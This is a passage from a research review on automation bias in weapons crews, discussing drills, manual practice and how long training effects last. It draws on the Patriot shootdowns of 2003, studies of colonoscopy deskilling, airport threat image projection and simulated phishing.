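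The largest body of data shows what people do after committing to an answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 34% of the time. People who disagreed with the AI therefore mostly kept their first answer, rejecting 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice (a d′ of about 0.4).

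Sticking to a first judgement helps a weapons crew if that judgement is "friendly airliner" and the computer's label is "hostile", but it does harm if the crew has wrongly convinced itself that it sees a fighter and the computer shows a climbing airliner, as on the Vincennes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before they see an AI's answer. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a wrong first estimate.

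One way around the problem is to show operators the data without the verdict. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the evidence an AI had gathered, but not its conclusion, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This approach might work for crews watching slow aircraft, but hardly for crews facing ballistic missiles.

#### A forced step is not a trained habit

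In these experiments, the software made people pause. Participants in the decide-first condition could not skip the first decision, and nobody tested whether they would still make one when the software no longer required it. Trained crews need to do so, because the display they use in combat may show the label at once.

No published experiment appears to have drilled people in a check until it was habitual, stopped enforcing it, and then given them wrong advice. Skitka's students who had no on-screen prompt partly fit this design, but they had only been told that they must verify and had not practised doing so.

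*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises the study closest to these drills. The study randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise judging ten health claims in one of three ways: with an AI that gave its verdict at once, with an AI that showed evidence and required a judgement before giving its verdict, or with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims from evidence cards, without an AI verdict. Those who had practised making a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen it at once. Their estimated odds of a right answer were about 21% lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

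The AI in that study was always right, so participants could not learn to resist a wrong verdict, and ten claims are far fewer repetitions than a military drill would involve. The study therefore does not show that drilling a check fails, and results for forced steps cannot replace results about training.

### How hard the check is

People skip a check that takes more effort than it seems to be worth. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review, which found that people are more likely to trust automation unduly when it is harder to verify that it is working properly.

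Difficult checks can also make decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to replace a right answer as a wrong one. This ratio would be worse with a more reliable aid, unless people became much better at choosing when to override it.

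Checks before firing should take seconds and have a clear answer. "Confirm that the track is hostile" requires the operator to redo the whole identification that the computer was supposed to do. "Is it climbing?" takes one reading to answer, and "Do you have a friendly aircraft returning on this bearing?" takes one radio call. A crew can ask narrow questions like these every time, although they miss some errors that a full review would catch.

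### Whether the check is independent

A check is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the aid's. Suppose an aid labels one friendly track in 100 as hostile, and a check misses one error in ten. If their errors are independent, then out of 10,000 friendly tracks, the aid will mislabel about 100 and the check will miss about 10 of those.

| Where the check gets its information | Mislabelled | Caught by the check | Missed by both |
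|---|---|---|---|
| From an independent source | 100 | 90 | 10 (one in 1,000) |
| From data that caused half of the aid's errors | 100 | 45 | 55 (about one in 180) |
| From the same faulty data as the aid | 100 | About 0 | About 100 (one in 100) |

The check misses one error in ten only when its information is accurate. If it uses the same data that misled the aid, it will confirm nearly every mislabelled track. A second, equally good independent check would lower the overall error rate to one in 10,000, but having a dozen more people read the same faulty data would leave it near one in 100 while making the crew much more certain.

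The identification query in the Tornado shootdown was not an independent check, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft. The Army later began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system about its classifications, but this check has a similar limit. Their questions may reveal that a classification rests on weak evidence, but if the radar itself is wrong, the answers will be wrong too.

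People who never see the aid's answer can still make the same mistakes it does, because some cases are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues measured this when they tested a different procedure on their ten datasets. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If human and AI errors were unrelated, the two figures should have been about equal.

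The procedure was still 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate, which makes it a poor fit for a crew whose main fear is firing on a friendly aircraft. Such a crew could keep the separate judgements but change the tie-break, holding fire after any disagreement until an outside source answers. This would prevent more wrong engagements but also delay more right ones.

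### The F/A-18 shootdown

The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 happened while commanders were trying to add a check. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged anything. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Electromagnetic interference in the radar then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries' engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

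The director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer would fire at the track as soon as a launcher was ready. The director either did not know this or did not remember it at that moment, and the first available launcher fired.

The PAC-3 interceptor turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker found the Navy F/A-18 instead. Hawley has never believed the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

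Standby delayed firing, but it was not a verify-before-engage drill. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that anyone had specified what the second look should examine, who should do it, or what result would allow the crew to proceed. Preparing the launchers also removed the only thing preventing them from firing. A workable drill needs to separate preparing to fire from allowing fire, with the check between them. The Army's later Weapon Safe setting separates these actions, though an operator can still consent to firing without checking anything.

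It is also unclear which check would have worked. An identification query would not have helped and might have misled the crew, since neither a false missile track nor a real missile sends a reply. Asking whether friendly aircraft were nearby might have turned up the F/A-18, but the crew would have had no reason to connect it with a ballistic missile. Asking whether a second radar also detected the missile would have helped only if the interference had not affected that radar too, and crews have little time to ask when the threat is a ballistic missile.

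Checking the system's state looks more practical. If the director had been required to say which mode the batteries were in before changing the launchers' status, the danger might have become obvious. Soldiers in Drzymala's interviews ranked losing track of the mode as a greater threat to the mission than automation bias. This shootdown shows why a drill should check the weapon's state as well as the target.

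Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to do so. The board judged that there had been enough evidence to abort, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight bias. Whether or not the reprimand was fair, the experiments on imposed accountability give little reason to think that the threat of one would make later crews check more.

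### Habit and thought

The argument for drilling a check is that habits survive stress. A frightened crew with seconds to act has little attention for deciding whether to verify, and is more likely to do whatever it has practised most. The Patriot crews of 2003 are worrying evidence of this. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they did so under threat of attack.

However, the Army's own inquiry criticized Patriot training for letting rote drills take the place of thought. Hawley adds that such drills leave operators "brittle", a word engineers use for software that works in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in unusual ones. The crew is there to handle what the software cannot, so a crew with the same weakness adds little protection. An operator who has said "altitude checked" a thousand times, and found a problem once, may also start reciting the words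 without taking in the altitude.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if instructors train crews to check with an outside source automatically before every release, but vary the source's reply and the crew's next step enough between exercises that nobody can predict them. In some runs, the check should contradict the label. In others, the label should be right even though the track looks odd, so that a crew that holds fire whenever something looks strange lets a simulated missile through.

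When the result of a check varies between drills, instructors also have to grade whether the crew took in the result. A tick for each step shows only that the crew remembers the steps, because a crew can complete them all and learn nothing. Instructors find out more by stopping the exercise just before release and asking what the check showed, as the Berlin researchers did with their students. They can then ask what result would have made the crew hold fire, since a crew that cannot name one has not been checking.

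## Practising the task without automation

A crew can check the label that automation gives a track only if it can recognize a wrong one. Crew members can quickly read whether a track is climbing, but judging whether it behaves like an airliner takes skill, which they build by identifying tracks themselves.

Practice without the automation can serve three purposes. New operators can learn the task by hand before they use the aid. Qualified operators can keep up a skill that the aid leaves them little chance to use. Operators on a long watch can take a task back from the computer for a few minutes to restore their attention to it. Success at one purpose is weak evidence that the practice will achieve the others, because losing attention during a watch is a different problem from losing a skill over several years.

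### How skill could change reliance

An operator who can identify aircraft can check the machine's label against their own answer, so wrong labels should be easier to spot and d′ should rise. People who can't do the task, like much of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, lack this check.

Practice also builds confidence, which affects reliance separately. Lee and See's review reports that people who doubt their own ability are more inclined to leave the work to an automatic controller, and confident people to take over. But confidence without skill changes only how readily people reject advice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The crew of the Vincennes was also confident. Manual training could therefore produce under-trust if it raised operators' confidence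 more than their skill.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong. Before automation, operators stayed skilled by running the process every day. Automation removes that practice, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced after enough time spent monitoring. When this operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the process needs unusual handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

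Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this picture, but a supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.

The problem may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who rely on their old skills, but their successors never had those skills. Hawley and colleagues write that in air defence, too, perception, decision-making and the choice of response had passed from people to the machine. A soldier who joined a Patriot unit after automatic engagement became the default may never have developed much manual skill.

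Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator if that was not possible. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Manual practice keeps operators involved without making the aid look less reliable than it is.

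Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment. The studies she cites on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show the benefit of experience but don't measure how quickly skill fades. Hawley and colleagues think that poor implementation combined with inadequate training impairs skill, rather than automation itself. A larger gap, for reducing over-trust, is that Bainbridge was mostly concerned with whether operators could take over. A crew may be able to identify a track by hand and still accept the computer's label without trying to do so.

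### Learning the task by hand first

In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, the students had learned to find and fix faults by hand before they used the decision aid, but most of them still followed its false diagnosis. A few hours of manual training were therefore not enough to prevent over-trust. The training may still have reduced the number of students who followed the aid, but the experiment could not measure this because every student received it.

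An experiment with 56 students by Manzey and colleagues suggests that lost skill and over-trust can be separate problems. Students who used the most automated version of the aid had difficulty going back to manual work, but automation bias appeared with every version. Restoring someone's manual skill may therefore leave their tendency to accept the aid's advice unchanged.

### Skill loss in pilots and doctors

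The usual example of skill loss comes from aviation, where Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study of airline pilots is often cited as evidence that heavy use of automation erodes manual flying skills. Keeping an aircraft on its path by hand takes continuous, finely timed control, the kind of skill Bainbridge expected to deteriorate without use. Identifying a track depends more on judgement, so pilots' experience is only a rough guide to what happens to air-defence crews.

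Looking for growths in the bowel is closer to reading drone footage, because the doctor searches a moving picture for objects that an AI may also mark. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such an AI in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, measuring the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

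| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall occurred at all four clinics and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

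However, the researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for the whole period, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

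The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because the Polish doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. In contrast, a review of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. The doctors' own searching may have become worse even when AI was helping, or their patients may have changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI.

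Even if the fall was real, disuse does not explain it well. After the AI arrived, nearly half of the examinations in the study still took place without it, so the doctors were still getting plenty of unaided practice. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking growths. If the doctors had started waiting for the marks to appear, they may have carried that habit into examinations without AI.

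van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the study, proposed "AI-off" practice, meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. They also wanted hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate figures. They distinguish automation bias from a gradual shift of effort away from tasks the machine does well. That shift need not do harm if doctors put the effort to good use elsewhere and institutions preserve the skills they need when the machine fails.

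The clinics had in effect been running AI-off practice every week, which makes it look less promising. Deliberate practice, with someone telling doctors what they had missed, might work better than ordinary work with the AI switched off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

The study provides even less evidence about trust. The researchers did not record whether doctors accepted the AI's wrong marks or missed growths because the AI had not marked them. A doctor who now detects fewer growths unaided may be relying on the AI too much, or may just have become worse at spotting them. Similarly, if a weapons crew scored worse after a year with an aid, its commander would not know whether the crew relied on the aid too much or had lost skill.

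### Ten minutes of manual control

A brief return to manual work during a watch is meant to restore attention, and it has more direct experimental support. The evidence comes from a simple flight simulator in which people kept a symbol on target, managed the fuel supply and watched for engine malfunctions that an automated monitoring system sometimes missed.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, reports that non-pilots caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves, but only about 32% of those that the automation missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better overall, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% to 55%.

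In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual control helps people notice automation failures. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people who had been missing too many malfunctions took over. For the control group, the engine task stayed automated throughout. After the manual block, the first two groups caught significantly more automation failures than before.

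An early report of this design, in Morrison's collection, covers 18 people who were not pilots. All three groups caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the manual block, the two groups that had done it caught about 60%, and the control group caught about 30%. The difference shrank over the next half-hour. Pilots showed a similar improvement.

In another experiment, people took over the engine task twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection stayed above its starting level for the rest of a two-hour test. The researchers thought repeated manual blocks might prevent the decline indefinitely, but two hours is much shorter than many military watches.

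The manual blocks may also need to be fairly long. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute manual blocks. The students caught more malfunctions during these blocks, but the improvement did not carry over when the task was automated again. Jones tested nine students in each of six conditions, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

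The gain in the 1996 experiment looks more like renewed attention than better skill, which is unlikely because people could already do the task by hand and the effect faded too quickly. Manual practice might also work somewhat like failure exposure, since people who watch the engines themselves see malfunctions again and may remember what to look for. The design does not separate these explanations, and the detection rate alone is not enough to tell whether people also raised more false alarms.

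For a weapons crew, the closest equivalent to a missed engine malfunction is an attacker that the computer has not marked. Short blocks of manual work could therefore help crews catch these attackers, which verify-before-engage drills do not cover. There is much less reason to expect manual blocks to stop a crew from accepting a wrong label. Hilburn points out in *Dynamic decision aiding* that the evidence for switching between automated and manual work comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks, and deciding whether a track is hostile requires more than noticing that a gauge has moved.

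The selective rule would be awkward to use on a real watch. The experimenters knew which malfunctions each person had missed, but a battery commander does not know how many threats an operator has overlooked unless someone adds simulated ones to the screen. A fixed schedule is simpler and worked about as well in the experiments.

### Which weapons tasks people can do by hand

Manual practice suits some parts of a weapons crew's job much better than others.

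| Task | Can people do it by hand? | Possible practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an aircraft from its track | Yes, with enough time | Hide the computer's label until the crew has chosen one |
| Finding targets in drone or satellite images | Yes, but more slowly | Search with the AI's markings off, then compare |
| Spotting threats the computer has not marked | Yes, if the airspace is not too crowded | Take over the search for a few minutes during a watch |
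| Intercepting a ballistic missile | No | Practise choosing the mode, allowing fire and aborting |

Aegis and Patriot both have a mode in which a person identifies tracks, so crews can practise this without new equipment. Image analysts can practise unaided by switching off the AI's markings. In both cases, an instructor should know the right answers and give them afterwards, since people who never find out about their mistakes may gain confidence without gaining skill.

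No amount of practice would let a person guide an interceptor to a ballistic missile in time. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one, nobody should build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. When failures develop slightly more slowly, she thought operators could "buy time" with manual responses practised until they need little thought. For a Patriot crew, these might include returning the launchers to standby or aborting an interceptor in flight.

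In both of Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft, the computer had reported missiles, which crews cannot handle by hand. A crew that practised only on tracks labelled "aircraft" would have gained little experience in judging whether a reported missile was really a missile, as these cases required. Manual exercises should therefore include aircraft that the computer would label as missiles, though even that practice might not have saved the Tornado.

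Bainbridge also identified a limit that applies to slow tasks. If designers use a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a person cannot check its decisions by making them again. Practising without AI may make an image analyst better at catching mistakes that a person can see, such as a tractor marked as a missile launcher. It will help much less if the AI has picked out a camouflaged vehicle from details that no analyst can make out.

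### What the practice costs

Manual practice takes up training time, and American Patriot crews had little to spare. It also takes effort away from other work. In a 24-person experiment reported in Morrison's collection, automating one of three simulator tasks improved performance on the other two by about a quarter to half of a standard deviation. Operators will probably lose some of that benefit while they do the task by hand.

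In another of the Navy-funded experiments, people performed worse the more often a task switched between them and the computer, although early results suggested that the loss was smaller when they controlled the switching themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) also describes the loss in performance from handovers as a problem for alternating control over the long term. One ten-minute block of manual practice in a watch is therefore easier to justify than a change every few minutes.

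The most serious drawback is weaker protection during practice. A battery crew that turns off its automation may miss a missile, just as a doctor who turns off a useful AI may miss an adenoma. Simulators avoid this risk but don't help an operator whose attention is drifting on a real watch. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* proposes reducing automation during quiet periods, partly because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. Operators also have the most time for manual work in these periods, though an attack could begin during one.

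A battery could reduce that risk by leaving the computer running and hiding its labels from one operator while a colleague still saw them. The operator would identify each track, then compare the answers with the computer's labels, and the colleague would step in if a threat appeared. This arrangement needs two people, so it would be hard to staff in a control station where only two work directly with the system.

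## How long the effects of training last

The benefit of ten minutes of manual work shrank within half an hour. A weapons crew may go months after a course before the automation first gives it a wrong label, so armed forces need to know how much of the training's effect will remain by then.

How long the effects of training seem to last depends on what an evaluator measures. An operator's stated trust in the aid can return to its old level while the operator still opens the altitude window on every track. An operator can also keep opening the window but no longer recognise an altitude that doesn't fit the label. A crew that keeps this skill but stops checking would do well in an exam that told it to look for wrong labels, then accept the same labels on an ordinary watch.

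Trust and checking diverged in this way among the 88 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' Berlin experiment. The experiment lasted only about two hours, so nobody knows how the students would have behaved a week later.

### Where the record stops

The other experiments on automated advice add little evidence about how long the effects last. Skitka's students flew right after their lesson. Trattner's retest came about eight days after the practice, the longest gap in any of the experiments described so far, but it measured skill at judging claims, not reliance on an aid.

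Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that had measured any cognitive bias at least two weeks after training or another intervention meant to reduce it. They found only 12, none of which waited longer than 12 weeks and none of which studied automation bias. Their search terms centred on "debiasing", so they could have missed a study that called the problem complacency or misplaced trust. But the experiments that support training against over-trust, including all those on failure exposure, provide no evidence about how much of the effect remains a month after the course.

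### Why checking less can be reasonable

An operator who remembers the course perfectly may still have good reason to check less as time passes. A simple model shows why. Suppose a trainee starts with no view about how often an aid fails and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After watching the aid for a while, the trainee's best estimate is:

estimated failure rate = (failures seen + 1) / (events seen + 2)

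If the aid fails twice in ten training events, the trainee estimates its failure rate as (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 25%. The aid then works without failure in service. The table compares this trainee with one who saw no failures in training.

| | Two failures in ten training events | No failures in ten training events |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 3/12 = 25% | 1/12 = 8.3% |
| After 100 faultless events in service | 3/112 = 2.7% | 1/112 = 0.9% |
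| After 500 faultless events in service | 3/512 = 0.6% | 1/512 = 0.2% |

The first trainee's estimate of the aid's error rate is always three times the second's, so in one sense the effect of training is permanent. But both estimates soon become small. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 events, the first trainee's estimate is still too high after 500 events, so the trainee's trust becomes better calibrated as the estimate falls.

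Checking is worthwhile if the estimated failure rate, multiplied by the harm of acting on a wrong label, is greater than the harm done by the time the check takes. If acting on a wrong label is only 20 times as bad as spending time on a check, checking stops being worthwhile for the first trainee after 48 faultless events. If it is 1,000 times as bad, checking remains worthwhile for almost 3,000 faultless events.

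On a quiet watch, shooting down a friendly aircraft is far more than 1,000 times as bad as losing a few seconds, so the crew should keep checking the aid's labels through any run of correct ones it is likely to see. Under missile attack, the battery might lose its chance to intercept in those few seconds, so firing without checking could be the better choice. If an instructor justifies checking by how often the aid fails, operators will soon find that reason weaker as they see the aid perform well. The harm a mistake would do is a better reason, because it stays the same however well the aid performs.

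Knowing where the aid fails also slows the decline. Suppose all ten training events involved aircraft on a return route, and such aircraft make up one track in 20 in service. After 500 tracks in service, an operator will have seen only 25 on the route. An operator who counts these separately will have an estimate of 3/37, or about 8%, for the route, compared with 0.6% for an operator who lumps all the tracks together.

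Real operators will differ from the model. Some may not count staged failures because an instructor caused them, and for these operators the training will have lost its effect by the first day of service. Others may keep checking from habit after their estimate of the error rate has fallen, as the Berlin students seem to have done. Operators will also count wrong labels they don't detect as successes, which lowers the estimate further.

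### Training against other biases

The closest evidence that covers a period of months comes from training against other biases, and it applies to weapons crews only by analogy. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments run for an American intelligence research agency. In each, participants either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or spent about an hour playing a detective game designed to provoke the same three. The game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice at correcting the biases.

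The researchers tested everyone before the training, immediately afterwards and again online, eight weeks later in the first experiment (196 people) and 12 weeks later in the second (192 people). They measured how biased people's answers were and, separately, how well people could recognise each bias and tell it from the others. The knowledge gains below are differences between average scores on a 100-point scale.

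| Training | Reduction in bias, immediately | Reduction in bias, at follow-up | Gain in knowledge, immediately | Gain in knowledge, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, followed up at 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 23 points | 12 points |
| Video, followed up at 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 34 points | 15 points |
| Game, followed up at 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 27 points | 15 points |
| Video, followed up at 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 35 points | 13 points |

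At follow-up, people had kept about three-quarters or more of the reduction in bias but only about 40% to 55% of the gain in knowledge. The video taught people more about the biases than the game did, but the game generally reduced the biases more. A quiz on automation bias would therefore be a poor way to decide when a crew needs a refresher, because crew members may forget the definitions and still behave better than they did before training.

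The game's effect on confirmation bias faded faster than its average effect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes, and of the six biases it is probably the closest to what happened on the Vincennes. The game reduced it by 1.09 standard deviations at first but by only 0.58 after eight weeks.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, and about a fifth of the people who completed the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. Repeating the test may itself have improved the results. Korteling and colleagues describe another study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played a training game.

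Only one of the 12 studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed tested whether training changed behaviour outside the training setting. Business students who had played the first detective game later worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested the game's effects. The trained students were less likely to choose the reckless option, by 19% according to Korteling and colleagues and by 29% according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after about 11 days.

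Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a narrow "trick", looking for evidence against whatever hypothesis they were given, and that their thinking had not otherwise changed. That is a fair objection to claims that training improves judgement in general, but it matters less for a weapons crew. A verify-before-engage drill is also a narrow trick, and a crew that still performed it properly after six weeks would have learned what it needed.

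Other studies are less encouraging. Bishop et al. (2026) write in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* that when training reduces a bias, the reduction tends to be modest and typically lasts a few weeks.

### Why people miss rare targets

A wrong label that appears once in 1,000 tracks is a rare target, and psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets in X-rays, baggage and simpler displays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where a target was present about half the time with searches where it was present at most 30% of the time, usually 2% to 5%.

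When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their decision threshold (c) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

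If weapons crews respond similarly, their readiness to reject a label will fade first after a course, while their ability to recognise a wrong one remains. An exam in which a third of the labels are wrong would not reveal this, because frequent errors would restore the crew's readiness during the exam. Evaluators need to include some tests in which wrong labels are almost as rare as in service.

Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most of the feedback confirms that no target was there, which reinforces the expectation that targets are scarce. Similarly, an instructor who confirms each correct label in a long exercise where most labels are correct may be teaching the crew not to expect wrong labels.

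The shift has proved hard to reverse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including adding a second searcher and making people respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long runs of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from a greater readiness to report a target, which is equivalent to suspicion in a weapons crew.

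*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in one in ten ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped the students find more of the rare Ts, whether the added trials were grouped together or spread through the task. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less, which suggests that the students became better at detecting Ts and not just more willing to report them. However, false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′.

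In a second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, a T and an O. When every added trial contained the same target, the students became better at finding that one but not the other. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this happened because the added trials drew people's eyes towards shapes resembling the frequent target. This fits the Berlin finding that people apply what they learn from a failure only to the function that failed, so a refresher, like the original course, needs to stage more than one kind of failure.

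These benefits appeared within a single session. They support giving operators a short warm-up before a watch, with many wrong labels and immediate feedback, but they do not show that the warm-up would still help the next day. Inserting targets is also not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

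### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

The closest thing to a permanent refresher is the airport practice of inserting test images into everyday work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent of how to keep radar monitors and factory inspectors efficient. In airports, the method is called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there.

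Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the fictitious threats also did better in the covert tests, with their odds of finding a real item rising by almost half for each standard deviation of improvement on the inserted images.

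The average share of fictitious threats that screeners found also rose over the four years, as it should if the images work as a permanent refresher. However, screeners may have come to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The study also had no comparison group of screeners working without the images. Becker and colleagues mention research that found higher detection in airports that had adopted the system than in those that had not, but other differences between the airports could explain that.

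Measuring one person's skill takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a first indication of who was better at the job, and an average of 214 for the higher standard they recommend before a result has consequences for the individual. Five staged failures in a missile crew's annual exercise would be far too few to tell whether one operator's skill has faded. A service could still learn whether skill was fading overall by pooling the results from many crews.

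#### The danger of false tracks in a live weapon system

A navy or army could copy the airports by adding false tracks to an on-duty crew's screens. The crew would have to stay alert, and its commander would get a continuous measure of performance. But the airport system is safe because a mistake over a fictitious gun wastes only a little time. The bag stays where it is, and the screener inspects the same X-ray again after the software removes the fake image.

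A missile crew might fire at a false track, as happened in the F/A-18 shootdown. Engineers could block the launchers whenever a false track was on the screen, but then the battery could not defend itself during the test. If batteries shared their tracks, the false one might also reach a crew that did not know about the test.

The crew could also dismiss a real attack as a test. If the computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and instructors add wrong labels at the airport's rate of 29 in every 1,000, then 29 out of every 30 errors the crew notices will be tests. A crew that had learned this might well become slower to act on the real error. Airport screeners face a related risk. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe after the system indicates that there is no fictitious threat.

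Training against commission errors would also require putting wrong labels on tracks, perhaps by marking a friendly airliner as hostile. Doing that on a console that can release weapons would create the danger the training is meant to prevent. Because the benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is irreversible, staged errors belong on a simulator, or on a separate console that replays recorded tracks and has no connection to the launchers. But the crew will then know it is being tested and may check more carefully than it does on watch.

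### Simulated phishing

Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, messages designed to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. Spotting phishing is somewhat like checking a reliable aid, because nearly all the emails people receive are genuine, they have other work to do, and a single mistake can do serious damage. Employers have run these programmes for months, much longer than most laboratory experiments last.

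The results conflict. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous simulated phishing with immediate feedback halved employees' susceptibility within six to eight months in an organisation of more than 1,300 people. All the employees took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and it is unclear how much of the fall the programme caused. New employees accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks during periods when they made up less than a tenth of the workforce, so part of the later improvement may have come from newcomers settling in.

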